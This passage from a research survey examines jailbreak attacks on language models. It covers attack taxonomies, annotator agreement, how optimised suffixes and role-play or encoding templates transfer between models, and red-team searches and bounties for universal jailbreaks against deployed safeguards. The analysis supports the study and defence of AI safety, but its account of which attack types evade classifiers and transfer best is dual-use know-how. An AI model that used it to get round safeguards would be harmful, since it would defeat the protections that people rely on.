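Maple and colleagues apply the common division between hand-made and reusable attacks within the perturbation family. They define plain perturbations as manual edits to one prompt, such as deliberate misspellings or paraphrases. Transfer perturbations are meant for reuse and come from automated rewriting or long campaigns of probing. A suffix that an optimiser finds for a single request fits neither category, because it is generated automatically but not meant for reuse.

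They also want an attack's place in the tree to depend only on what an annotator can observe in the prompt, which is harder to reconcile with the two categories. A misspelled request looks the same whether a person typed it or a program generated it as one of thousands of variants. Both categories have a leaf for paraphrases, and an annotator can't tell from the text of a paraphrase whether its author hoped to use it again. This matters little inside the benchmark, because MLCommons records where each attack came from. Anyone who applied the tree to prompts collected elsewhere would often lack that information.

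Adding up leaves wouldn't give the share of automated attacks either. Role-play templates belong to the overt carriers whether a person or a program such as GPTFuzzer wrote them, while prompts that a search procedure assembles from pieces belong to composition and ordering.

### What version 1.0 covers

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) kept the tree unchanged for the first full test, which appeared in October 2026. It assigns each attack it implements to one leaf, again by dominant mechanism, so all the prompts an attack produces share its label.

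They implemented 12 attacks, with at least one in each of the eight categories. Each attack belongs to one leaf, so at least five of the 17 leaves went untested. They also dropped the attack in the content framing category after finding a limitation in their automated judge, so the published results cover 11 attacks in seven categories. The results come from eight open-weight (downloadable) models and 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm.

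The test deliberately excludes images, agents that use tools, attacks that unfold over several messages and attacks that need access to a model's internals. Version 0.7 also excludes cross-language attacks, which version 0.5 had included.

Across all models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack, a resilience gap of 7.57 points. The share varied far more between attack categories. Role-play and templates produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and wrappers and schemas 32.8%. The rates for encoding, direct overrides and both kinds of perturbation were between 12.0% and 14.9%.

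With differences this large, the mix of attacks can change a model's score considerably. If a test set contains only role-play attacks (35.7%) and attacks from the weakest category (12.0%), the average is about 24% when half of the attacks are role-play and about 14% when a tenth are, even though the models behave the same. Maple and colleagues report a gap of 7.57 points, compared with 19.8 points in version 0.5. They don't treat the drop as evidence of safer models, because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed.

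The judge's errors make the category figures less certain. On responses that people had labelled, it marked 16.4% of the unsafe ones as safe and 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. If it mislabelled safe responses that often across the whole benchmark, the reported rate of unsafe answers would be at least 37.9%, about twice what it was. The labelled responses must therefore differ from the typical ones, so the size of the error in each category is unknown.

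When an attack produces an invalid prompt, the testers also use the labels to choose a replacement, which comes from a different attack in the same category. This assumes that attacks in one category are roughly interchangeable. There is some reason to doubt that, because Hong and colleagues measured very different success rates for TAP and GPTFuzzer, which share labels in their scheme. Outsiders can't check the assumption for this benchmark because MLCommons keeps the identity of the attacks secret, partly so developers can't train their models against them, and shows the details only to authorised reviewers.

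### Attacks tied to one target

In *BELLS-O* (June 2026), Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia test 33 systems, including safety classifiers and general-purpose models used as classifiers. They want to know whether these systems detect jailbreaks regardless of the target model, so they exclude prompts produced by gradient-based optimisation, as in GCG, or by a model that repeatedly revises its attack, as in PAIR. They argue that such prompts are tied to the target model used to find them.

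Even so, their list of 13 techniques includes "adversarial suffix". This is consistent with the exclusion as long as the name refers to a technique and not to the output of a search. Waibl and colleagues include what they call the "canonical patterns" of the excluded families, but don't rerun the optimisation for each target. Their suffix prompts are meant to show what an optimised attack looks like.

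That is reasonable for testing a classifier, which should block a dangerous prompt whether or not it would have worked. But it limits what a detection rate means, because a classifier might recognise the standard pattern and still miss a newly optimised suffix, perhaps one optimised against that classifier. Some of the prompts may also fail on every chatbot, which would make them only attempted jailbreaks.

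MLCommons makes almost the opposite assumption about the same kind of attack. In version 0.7, it classes suffixes found by automated search as transfer perturbations, which are reusable by definition. Neither assumption holds in general. The suffixes that Zou and colleagues optimised on small open models in 2023 often worked on GPT-3.5, so they weren't tied to one target. But Maple and colleagues found in version 1.0 that attacks optimised for one model don't always work on others.

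Version 1.0 handles the problem by excluding models instead of attacks. If the testers used a model to create or tune an attack, they aren't supposed to score that model. When an optimiser has tailored an attack to one model, the benchmark therefore measures how well the attack transfers to others. The testers scored one small Qwen model even though it had helped to generate one of the attacks, so its resilience gap may be too large.

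Waibl and colleagues apply every technique themselves, so they know each sample's label in advance. They started with 720 plain requests, 100 of them harmless, and filled nine slots for each request, with one sample per slot. Eight of the slots have one technique each. Five techniques that work on the model "psychologically", including role-play, share the ninth because it is expensive to have a language model write a scenario for each prompt. After 74 translations failed a quality check, 6,406 samples remained. About 66% of them belong to the obfuscation category and 11% to the psychological one. These shares reflect the cost of making the samples and don't measure how often attackers use each technique.

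### Coarse types for testing judges

In *JailMeter* (July 2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues test which judges can tell a successful jailbreak from a failed one. They use five broad types of attack from an earlier survey: manual, optimisation-based, generation-based, implicit and multi-turn. They considered finer schemes, including those of Chu and colleagues and Hong and colleagues, but some published attacks work by changing how a model generates text, so they can't be included in a collection of prompts.

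The five types aren't based on a single criterion. "Manual" and "optimisation-based" describe how someone produced the attack, while "multi-turn" describes how many messages it takes. An attack that a model carries out over several messages could reasonably go under generation-based or multi-turn. MLCommons would reject such a scheme, but here the types mainly serve to keep the collection varied.

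Huang and colleagues applied 11 attack methods to 60 forbidden questions, for a total of 660 attacks. They ran these on GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, and removed responses that contained typical refusal phrases. They then labelled 330 of the remaining responses by hand according to whether the attack had succeeded. Each method contributed equally to the original 660, but a method that the model refused more often would have fewer responses left after the filter. The balance between attack types in the final set therefore depends partly on GPT-4o mini's refusals.

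### One combined attack under two rules

An attack can put an encoded request inside a role-play story. In the MLCommons tree, the story falls under "overt carriers" and the encoding under "encoding abuse", so an annotator has to decide which dominates. One annotator might choose role-play because the story makes up most of the text, while another might choose encoding because it hides the request from a safety classifier.

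They could try to determine which part dominates by removing one at a time. If the full attack succeeded on 60 of 100 requests, but on only 20 without the story and 45 without the encoding, the story would contribute more and the attack would go under role-play. On a second model with a stricter input classifier, the encoding might matter more, and the same text would then get a different leaf. This would violate the requirement that the leaf depend only on what is observable in the prompt. If removing either part had the same effect, neither would dominate, and the attack would have no leaf in the tree.

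The multiple-label rule of Hong and colleagues gives the attack one label for the story and one for the encoding, so annotators don't have to decide which part matters more. We can compare the totals under each rule using a hypothetical set of ten attacks. Four use only role-play, three use only encoding and three combine them. In this example, annotators who must choose one label find role-play dominant in two of the combined attacks and encoding dominant in the third.

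| Counting rule | Role-play | Encoding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label, by dominant mechanism | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| One label, combined attacks left out | 57% | 43% | 100% of the remaining seven |
| Every label that applies | 70% | 60% | 130% |
| Combined attacks count half in each category | 55% | 45% | 100% |

All four rows describe the same attacks. When each attack has one label, the shares add up to 100% and each test result enters only one category's average, which makes successive versions of a benchmark easier to compare. But a single label leaves out part of the attack. If a developer improves a classifier's ability to decode text, some attacks labeled as role-play may stop working, and readers would wrongly conclude that the model had become better at resisting role-play.

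Allowing multiple labels per attack avoids this error but can lead readers to misinterpret the percentages. A reader who sees that 70% of attacks use role-play may assume that only 30% use encoding, when the figure is 60%. Success rates by category also overlap, because a successful attack that combines two categories raises the rate for both.

A grid partly solves the problem of labels that answer different questions. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) uses one with four kinds of target and six kinds of technique to check which parts of the threat existing benchmarks collectively cover. The grid comes from a taxonomy of 507 attack types, based on 932 studies and threat modelling. If every attack goes into one cell, a grid can record two facts about it and the cells' shares still add up to 100%. But it doesn't help with an attack that combines two techniques, because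 both belong on the same axis.

The best practice is probably to record every label and mark one as primary, as Zhou and colleagues did for the weaknesses in their survey. Readers can still calculate single-label totals from such a record, and it keeps the labels that a single-label list would lose. However, annotators have more work because they must decide on each label separately.

### Whether annotators agree

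A one-leaf rule ensures that each annotator gives one answer, but two annotators may still give different ones. In version 0.7, Maple and colleagues therefore require independent annotators to reach the same result, and they wrote definitions, boundary rules and examples to make that possible. The simplest way to test how well the rules work is to have two people label the same attacks and count how often they agree.

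Raw agreement can be misleading, because two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two annotators sort 100 attacks into hand-crafted and automated. Each calls 70 of them hand-crafted, and they agree on 80 attacks:

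| | Second annotator: hand-crafted | Second annotator: automated |
|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: hand-crafted** | 60 | 10 |
| **First annotator: automated** | 10 | 20 |

If the two annotators had assigned these labels at random in the same proportions, both would have chosen "hand-crafted" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the attacks and "automated" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Chance agreement is therefore 58%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. The annotators achieved roughly half of the agreement possible beyond chance, and researchers usually call a kappa of this size moderate.

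Both annotators would report that 70% of the attacks are hand-crafted, even though they disagree about one attack in five, because their disagreements cancel out in the total. Matching totals are therefore weak evidence that the labels are reliable. A study that calculates a success rate for each category also needs the individual labels to be right.

Kappa also depends on how common each category is. With the same 80% raw agreement, it would be 0.60 if both annotators called half of the attacks hand-crafted. If both called 90% hand-crafted, chance agreement would be 82% and kappa would be about −0.11, and the annotators would never agree that an attack was automated. The number of categories matters too. With 17 equally common leaves, chance agreement is only about 6%, so 80% raw agreement gives a kappa of about 0.79. This higher kappa reflects lower chance agreement and doesn't show that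 a 17-leaf tree is easier to apply than a two-way division.

MLCommons publishes agreement figures in version 1.0, but they measure how consistently reviewers judged responses. Nine reviewers labelled the same 40 responses, and Maple and colleagues report a reliability of 0.88 for the final verdict of safe or unsafe. Reliability was lower for the two scores behind the verdict, at 0.54 for whether a response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and 0.63 for whether it gives practical help. Maple and colleagues don't name the coefficient, and basic Cohen's kappa compares only two annotators. A single reviewer labelled each of the other 819 responses.

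Version 1.0 has no such figure for its attack labels, so we don't know whether two people would give the 12 attacks the same leaves. The gap between the verdict and its component scores suggests that agreement would depend on the level of detail. Reviewers can disagree about a component and still reach the same verdict, and annotators could likewise disagree about the leaf but agree on the family. Merging categories cannot lower raw agreement, so high agreement on the four families would be weak evidence of agreement on the 17 leaves.

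Neither BELLS-O nor JailMeter reports a figure for agreement on attack types, but such a figure is less necessary for them. Their researchers made the attacks with known methods, so each label comes from the method rather than from someone's reading of the prompt. This works only for attacks that the testers produce themselves. Someone sorting prompts from a forum usually has only the text and has to guess whether a person or a program wrote it.

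## Experiments on whether an attack works a second time

The most direct way to test whether an attack is reusable is to send the same artefact to the same model again, put a new request into it, or try it on a different model. Researchers have done all three and usually find that an attack works again on some requests and models but not on others. Whether it counts as "universal" or "transferable" depends on the threshold the tester sets.

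### The 2023 suffixes on other models

Zou and colleagues made the best-known claim that an attack can be reused. After finding single suffixes that worked on many requests to one model, they tested whether suffixes would also work on models they hadn't used in the search. For this test, they optimised suffixes on small open models from the Vicuna and Guanaco families and tried them with 388 new requests on five commercial models of the time. They counted a response as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt at the task. Without any attack, the success rate was 8.0% on GPT-4 and below 2% on the other four models.

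| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 | Models at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One short suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% | 0 of 5 |
| Three short suffixes joined into one | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% | 1 of 5 |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% | 2 of 5 |

Zou and colleagues described their attacks as "highly transferable", but none of the short suffixes reached 50% on any of these five models. With a threshold of 40%, the counts in the last column become one, one and four. The suffixes still had an effect where they fell short of 50%. The one in the table more than tripled the success rate on GPT-4. On Claude 2 it succeeded on about seven of the 388 requests.

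The table also shows that a change that strengthens an attack on one model can weaken it on another. Joining the suffixes made the attack more effective on GPT-3.5 but less effective on GPT-4, which often failed to interpret the longer input and responded with a request for clarification. A tester with access only to GPT-3.5 would therefore have chosen a less effective suffix for GPT-4.

The benchmark HarmBench (Mazeika et al., 2024) tested three versions of the GCG optimiser. One made a separate suffix for each request, another made a single suffix for many requests, and the third applied suffixes to models that weren't used in the search for them. A result labelled only "GCG" could therefore concern an instance-specific, universal or transferred attack.

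Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested the transfer claim on 13 open models. They repeated the earlier optimisation with three of the same combinations of source models, producing three suffixes from each. They judged responses with Llama-Guard, a safety classifier, because they considered the text-matching rule used in earlier work brittle. They also subtracted each model's success rate without the suffix, so that models already willing to answer didn't inflate the suffix's measured success.

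The suffixes transferred inconsistently. Those from two of the three combinations had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, and those made only on Vicuna models had some effect on Guanaco-7B. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one version of Starling-7B, the average gain was zero. Developers had trained all three of these models with preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers. Meade and colleagues used the same 25 requests to make and test the suffixes, so unfamiliar requests can't explain the failures.

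They then optimised suffixes directly on models trained this way. On Llama-2-13B the average gain was 4 percentage points, or one request in 25, even though the optimiser had full access to that model. Suffixes made on either Llama-2-7B or Llama-2-13B did not transfer to the other. Two of the three suffixes made on both models together failed on both.

Meade and colleagues do not think this contradicts the 2023 results, some of which they reproduced, including the transfer to GPT-3.5. They object to the word "universal" and set a stricter standard for it. They call transfer consistent only if a suffix works on a majority of the other models, and a method reliable only if most of its runs produce a good suffix. Publishing the best suffix from several runs of an optimiser shows that a transferable suffix exists, but someone who runs the same program once may not get one.

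The results also separate reuse on new requests from reuse on other models. On models whose only refusal training was fine-tuning on example answers, most suffixes worked on new requests from five other collections. The same kind of suffix could therefore be close to universal on the model it was made for but useless on a model with different safety training.

### Rerunning an attack and reusing its output

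The 2023 and 2024 experiments studied one optimiser, whereas *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the work discussed earlier, compared 17 attacks on nine models with 160 forbidden questions. GPT-4 Turbo judged an attack successful only if the response did more than rephrase the question, answered it as the attacker wanted and contained some of the requested content. In the earlier version, Chu and colleagues found that this three-part rule matched 94.84% of human labels for 640 responses.

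For most of the study, the researchers ran each attack from scratch against each model. For the transfer test, they sent the texts that nine attacks had produced against Vicuna, unchanged, to the other eight models. Comparing the two experiments shows how much of an attack's success comes from its procedure and how much from the text it produces. The table gives averages over the same eight models for the five attacks that can run against all of them.

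| Attack | Run afresh on each model | Vicuna text reused |
|---|---|---|
| LAA (random search starting from a template) | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| TAP (written by another model, with weak drafts discarded) | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| DrAttack (splits and rewords the request) | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| GPTFuzzer (mutates existing templates) | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| PAIR (written by another model) | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| No attack | 0.40 | 0.40 |

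PAIR is the clearest case of a general pipeline whose prompts work mainly on the models it wrote them for. It succeeded on 63% of questions when it could write new prompts for each model, but its old prompts did no better on average than asking the question directly. TAP works much like PAIR but kept more of its advantage when its prompts were reused, so even closely related pipelines can produce prompts that differ in how well they transfer.

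Across all nine attacks, the reused texts succeeded 44% of the time on average, only four percentage points more than with no attack. This average is misleading because the models answered many of the 160 questions without an attack. The questions fall into 16 categories. In seven of them, including terrorism, malicious software and privacy, the models answered 10% or less without an attack, and the reused texts raised the average from 7% to 24%. In six milder categories, such as political campaigning and tailored professional advice, the models already answered 86% of questions, and the reused texts lowered this to 70%.

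Whether these attacks appear to transfer therefore depends on the requests tested. A tester would find that success more than tripled if they used only the seven strict categories, but that the attacks backfire if they used only the mild ones. Chu and colleagues suggest that some models detect the unusual text of a jailbreak and refuse because of it. This would also explain why the three Llama models they tested answered fewer questions with the reused texts than without them.

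The attack with the most reusable prompts on unprotected models can be the least effective once safeguards are added. Chu and colleagues added eight defences, including filters for improbable text and several safety classifiers. With all eight running, LAA's average success rate across all nine models fell from 0.87 to zero. PAIR's fell from 0.64 to 0.16, TAP's to 0.19 and DrAttack's to 0.36. LAA's prompts were the most transferable of the five attacks, but they are so similar to one another that they are easier to detect than PAIR's more varied prompts.

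Chu and colleagues also repeated the attacks that need only ordinary access every two weeks from January to August 2024, on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On 16 February, the name "GPT-3.5" began to point to a newer version of the model. Every attack except PAIR then became less effective, and the templates people had written and shared largely stopped working. The name "GPT-4" pointed to the same version throughout, and only two attacks became slightly less effective on it. These models are now old, but the comparison separates the effect of time from the effect of changing the model. Most of the loss came with the new version, which supports treating an updated system as a different model when reporting whether an attack can be reused.

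### The same data, trained twice

Commercial models differ in data, size, design and safety training all at once, so a failed transfer between two of them has many possible causes. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) varied these causes one at a time. They started with 75 models, three trained from scratch on each of 25 datasets. The three models for each dataset differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a model's starting values and the order in which it sees the data. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training with the examples in different orders, which produced 150 models. Each has about a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

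The researchers sent every model 3,212 jailbreak prompts and sampled 20 responses to each. A classifier called WildGuard judged whether each response was a refusal. They could then compare any two models prompt by prompt.

| What the two models share | Correlation of success rates across prompts | Prompts that work at least 90% of the time on one and also do on the other | Template leads of 10–20 points that reverse |
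|---|---|---|---|
| The same original training run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| The same data, but separate training runs | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither data nor training run | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Retraining the model, even on identical data, causes most of the drop, and changing the data as well adds little. Chang and colleagues also retrained one model twice from its original seed on their own hardware, and the results were closer to those for separate runs than to those for models that shared a run. Small uncontrolled differences in computation are apparently enough to change which jailbreaks work.

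The prompts included 91 jailbreak templates from HarmBench, so Chang and colleagues could test whether the best template on one model was also the best on another. The same template was best on both models in 67% of pairs that shared a training run, but in only 27% of pairs trained on the same data in separate runs. Each template had only 5 to 24 prompts, so some differences in which template ranked best are due to chance. But chance affects both kinds of pair, so it can't explain the whole gap.

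These results are less reassuring for defenders than the figure of 27% suggests. Chang and colleagues took the most successful 10% of prompts on one model and tried them on another model trained separately on the same data. The prompts succeeded 93% as often on the second model, so an attacker with a collection of strong prompts would lose little by switching to it. Claims about which single attack is best, and rankings of attacks only a few points apart, are less well supported.

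The table also shows how a yes-or-no label can exaggerate a small change. Chang and colleagues called a model reliably vulnerable to a prompt that worked at least 90% of the time. Even between models from the same training run, whose success rates were almost perfectly correlated, a quarter of the prompts that met this standard on one model missed it on the other. A prompt that works 17 times out of 20 misses the standard by one success, a difference that could easily be luck.

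It is unclear how far these figures apply to large commercial models. Chang and colleagues found the same pattern at 150 million and 300 million parameters, and with different safety data, but all their models came from one family. The judge's accuracy is less of a concern for the main comparison, because when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models themselves, results still matched more closely for models that shared a training run than for those that didn't.

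### Why some attacks carry over

In earlier work, text jailbreaks often transferred between language models, but two groups found that images optimised as jailbreaks hardly transferred between models that accept pictures. To explain this difference, Gupta and colleagues proposed that an attack can transfer when it changes the input that all models share, such as text, but usually cannot when it changes a model's internal representation, the numbers into which the model converts that input.

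They illustrate this with two simplified networks that give the same output for every input. The first computes

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ(x) is the internal representation of the input x, and w is the list of weights that turns it into an output. The second network stores the same information in rotated coordinates and adjusts its weights to match. Any change to x has the same effect on both networks, so an attack on the input transfers perfectly. A change δ made directly to the representation shifts the first network's output by w · δ, but shifts the second's by w · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation.

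If the rotation is random, the attack is as likely to push the second network away from the attacker's goal as toward it. The average push, in either direction, is about √(2/(πH)) of the attack's strength on the first network, where H is the number of dimensions in the representation. With 4,096 dimensions, a plausible size for a language model, this is a little over 1%.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation, so they also ran experiments. They optimised strings of internal codes that stand in for words but correspond to no actual text, and tried them on other language models with representations of the same size. They used GPT-4.1 mini to rate how helpful and harmful the answers were. Over five runs per model, the attacks mostly failed to transfer. They did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama model, which differed only in later fine-tuning and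 had nearly identical internal representations. The original attacks varied greatly in strength between runs, which weakens the comparison.

In a text-only test on 16 models that also accept images, suffixes were optimised on two models at a time and tested on the other 14. The same suffix could succeed on every request to one model and on none to another. Success tended to be higher when the target was built on the same language model as the source. Attacking the input therefore makes transfer possible, but not necessarily likely.

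Gupta and colleagues attribute the poor transfer of image attacks to large differences between models in the component that translates a picture into the language model's internal codes. However, *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* later reported images that raised success rates on several models that weren't used in the search, after the researchers constrained the optimiser to fit the source model less closely.

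The same kind of overfitting occurs in text attacks. Zou and colleagues found that transfer improved during the first half of one optimisation run and then declined, even though the suffix kept improving on the optimiser's measure. An attacker who chooses the suffix that scores best on the source model may therefore miss an earlier one that transfers better.

Other researchers try to explain transfer by what the models have in common. Zou and colleagues suggested that their suffixes worked well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. Chu and colleagues think that attacks transfer through their meaning more than through specific strings, which fits the weak transfer of GCG and the stronger transfer of LAA in their test. Hong and colleagues found that what seems to be the same LAA attack transferred best of those they compared, with an average success rate of about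 43%. They attribute this to tendencies that all language models share, such as continuing a text in the way it began, and to gaps in safety training common to many models.

In the experiment with 150 models, models trained on the same data were only slightly more alike than models trained on different data, which suggests that similar training data is not the main reason for transfer. All 150 had the same basic design and safety training, which may explain the large overlap that remained. Chang and colleagues also estimated how strong each HarmBench template was in general and how hard each request was to refuse. When they removed both effects, separately trained models agreed much less, and the gap between them and models from a shared run grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Much of what carries over seems to be the general strength of a template and the general ease of a request, while the success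 of a particular template with a particular request is more specific to the model.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provides similar evidence from tests of repeated random variation. According to Chang and colleagues' summary, the same prompts tended to be easy or hard to jailbreak across runs and models, though less so on one defended model. A request can therefore be reliably easy to jailbreak even when a different variation succeeds each time.

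### From one try to ten

A chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same artefact can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Larsen (2026), cited by Chang and colleagues, found that for about a quarter of prompts, this randomness changed whether a model refused. Saying that an attack "works" can therefore mean that it works every time or that it worked once in many attempts.

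Suppose a tester tries a role-play template on 20 forbidden requests, and calls it "universal" if it succeeds on at least 80% of them and "narrow" if it succeeds on less than 30%. Each time the tester sends any one of the requests in the template, the model has a 20% chance of complying. With one try per request, the template should succeed on about 4 of the 20. That is a universality of 0.2, so the tester calls it narrow.

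A colleague repeats the test with the same template, model and requests, but allows ten tries for each request and counts it as broken if any try succeeds. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰ = 0.89

The template should now succeed on about 18 of the 20 requests, and the colleague calls it universal. Both testers have applied their rule correctly, but the colleague has measured something closer to coverage within ten tries, even though the text never changed.

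The one-try result isn't enough to predict the ten-try result, which also depends on how the successes are spread over the requests. Each row of the table describes a template that is expected to succeed on 4 of 20 requests with one try.

| Chance of success on each request | Expected successes with one try | Expected successes with ten tries | Label after ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on all 20 | 4 | about 18 | Universal |
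| 40% on ten, none on the other ten | 4 | about 10 | Neither |
| 100% on four, none on the other 16 | 4 | 4 | Narrow |

The last template is better for an attacker who wants one of those four answers and can make only one attempt, while the first is better for one who can try many times and has no particular target. How many attempts are realistic depends on the attacker's situation. A provider may notice or block someone who keeps sending forbidden requests, but a person running an open model at home can try as often as they like.

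Published comparisons sometimes score more responses for some attacks or models than for others. Chu and colleagues judged a single final response for 16 of their 17 attacks, though several of these had first revised the prompt up to 50 times. For the other attack, which changes only generation settings, they collected 50 responses per question and counted a success if any of them qualified. It ranked third with an average of 0.68, partly because it had 50 chances to satisfy the judge. The PaLM-2 results of Zou and colleagues have a similar advantage because they count the best of eight responses.

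Retries also multiply a judge's mistakes. If a template never works but the judge mislabels 5% of refusals as successes, a tester who tries each request once would count about one success in 20 requests. With ten tries per request, the tester would count about 8, and with 50 tries about 18, which is enough to call a useless template universal. These figures assume that the errors are independent. In practice a judge may mislabel the same kind of refusal every time or not at all, so the false successes would probably build up more slowly.

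Errors larger than 5% do occur. Chang and colleagues found that the judge WildGuard often misclassified refusals of jailbreak prompts as compliance. Its labels gave an average compliance rate of 52.8%, which the researchers corrected to 27.8% after an audit. An attack with those averages would pass a threshold of one half before the correction and fall well below it afterwards. WildGuard's standard was also lenient, since it recorded only whether a model refused.

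Testers can avoid much of this confusion by sending each artefact several times and publishing the success rate for every request, along with a check of the judge against human labels. Readers could then estimate how likely the attack is to succeed in one try or ten, and apply a threshold that suits their purpose. They would still need new tests for any model not in the original set.

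## Searches for universal jailbreaks on deployed models

Laboratory transfer tests start with an attack and measure how widely it works. Developers and outside testers often start instead with a definition of "universal" and look for an attack that meets it on a system with all its safeguards running. Attacking a system in order to improve it is called red-teaming.

### How testers define "universal"

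Testers focus on universal jailbreaks because serious misuse usually requires many answers from the model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Davies contrasts a single toxic output with a method that reliably produces harmful and accurate information.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, worry about non-experts who want help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such people can't check the answers, so they need a method that works reliably, covers the vast majority of their questions and gives specific detail. Sharma and colleagues call a prompting approach universal if it does all this within one domain. They allow the approach to be automated, so a pipeline that writes a new artefact for each request could qualify.

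The definition of a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is closer to this report's definition of a template, because it requires the attack to work on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. OpenAI argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attacker who needed a separate jailbreak for each exchange would have to put in far more effort.

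Neither definition contains a number, so testers have to choose one. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested later versions of Anthropic's safeguards with almost the same rule that Sharma and colleagues used. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared models from four companies for FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security. They applied a looser rule to many more requests.

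| Search | Requests | What a universal jailbreak must do |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 10 | Answer all ten, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 8 | Answer all eight, with at least half the detail |
| Timm and colleagues | 72 in each of five domains | Succeed on about three quarters of the requests in at least one domain |
| OpenAI's private testers | "Multiple examples" | Meet grading criteria on these; OpenAI then tries the attack on longer tasks |

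The rules in the first two rows are much harder to satisfy than the one in the third. Suppose an attack works on 90% of possible requests in a domain. Its chance of working on all of ten randomly chosen requests is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, but it would almost certainly work on at least three quarters of 72. Anthropic's testers could therefore find no universal jailbreaks on a system where many attacks would count as universal under FAR.AI's rule.

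### Anthropic's bounties

Constitutional classifiers are safety classifiers trained on examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Sharma and colleagues placed an early version around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and invited 405 people to attack it. They judge that about 183 actively took part. They estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), so they claim only "over 3,000". The programme offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the ten requests the reported attack got the model to answer, and paid out $95,000 in total.

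Nobody found a universal jailbreak, because none of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten requests with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nine reports contained answers to more than six requests, and any with eight would have counted as universal if the rule had required only three quarters of the requests. When Sharma and colleagues required the full detail of an unprotected model, the best report contained answers to five requests, and the best attacker reached six by combining several reports.

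The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so it would have been unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues also concluded that the attackers who submitted the best reports had mostly exploited the grading rather than bypassed the safeguards. Some attackers reworded a request until it was nearly harmless, while others obtained very long answers that happened to contain many items on the grader's list.

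The choice of requests also mattered a great deal. More than 30 reports included an answer to the easiest of the ten requests, but only four included an answer to the hardest. Because an attack must get answers to all ten to count as universal, the hardest request largely determines the result, and replacing it could make a failed attack count as universal.

A year later, Cunningham and colleagues reported that red-teamers had found universal jailbreaks on some versions of these safeguards. The researchers used the same procedure with eight requests, and counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five. The four systems in the table were successive designs.

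| Safeguard | Queries by red-teamers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours each on average |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the question | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty at full detail; outside experts found some |
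| Final system, which adds probes of the model's activations | Over 1,700 hours of work | Lowest discovery rate of the four | None at full detail |

The first row doesn't refute the 2025 result, even though the basic design was the same, because a much more permissive filter is easier to bypass. The 2025 prototype refused nearly half of all traffic, whereas Cunningham and colleagues set the later classifiers to refuse about 0.1% of a public collection of conversations.

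On the third system, the bounty hunters found no attack that made it answer all eight requests in full detail. Expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks, but they needed automated tools and, according to Cunningham and colleagues, substantial effort. One group's failed search therefore did not reliably indicate what another group could find on the same system.

The table is weaker evidence of progress than it appears, for two reasons. First, "universal" meant half the detail of an unprotected model for the first two systems, but the results for the last two refer to detail comparable to an unprotected model's. An attack that answered all eight requests at half detail would therefore be consistent with the claim about the final system. Second, the counts are small. If the first two designs had been equally vulnerable per query, a split at least as favourable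 to the newer one would still have occurred about a quarter of the time. The longer discovery time also favours the newer design, but it comes from a single attack.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Timm and colleagues used a toolkit instead of a crowd of attackers. They collected 67 building blocks, mostly from research papers, code repositories and forums, and rewrote them to accept any request. Of these, 23 can carry a request on their own. The rest add something to the attack, transform its text or continue the conversation after the first answer. Each combination is a template in the sense used here. They avoided copying public prompts word for word because companies patch the exact texts that circulate widely. They expected the technique behind a prompt to stay useful longer than its exact wording.

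The blocks can form well over 100 million valid combinations. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 at random, spread evenly over the 23 core blocks. One experienced red-teamer built another 500 by hand from blocks that had worked well before, without tailoring them to any particular model.

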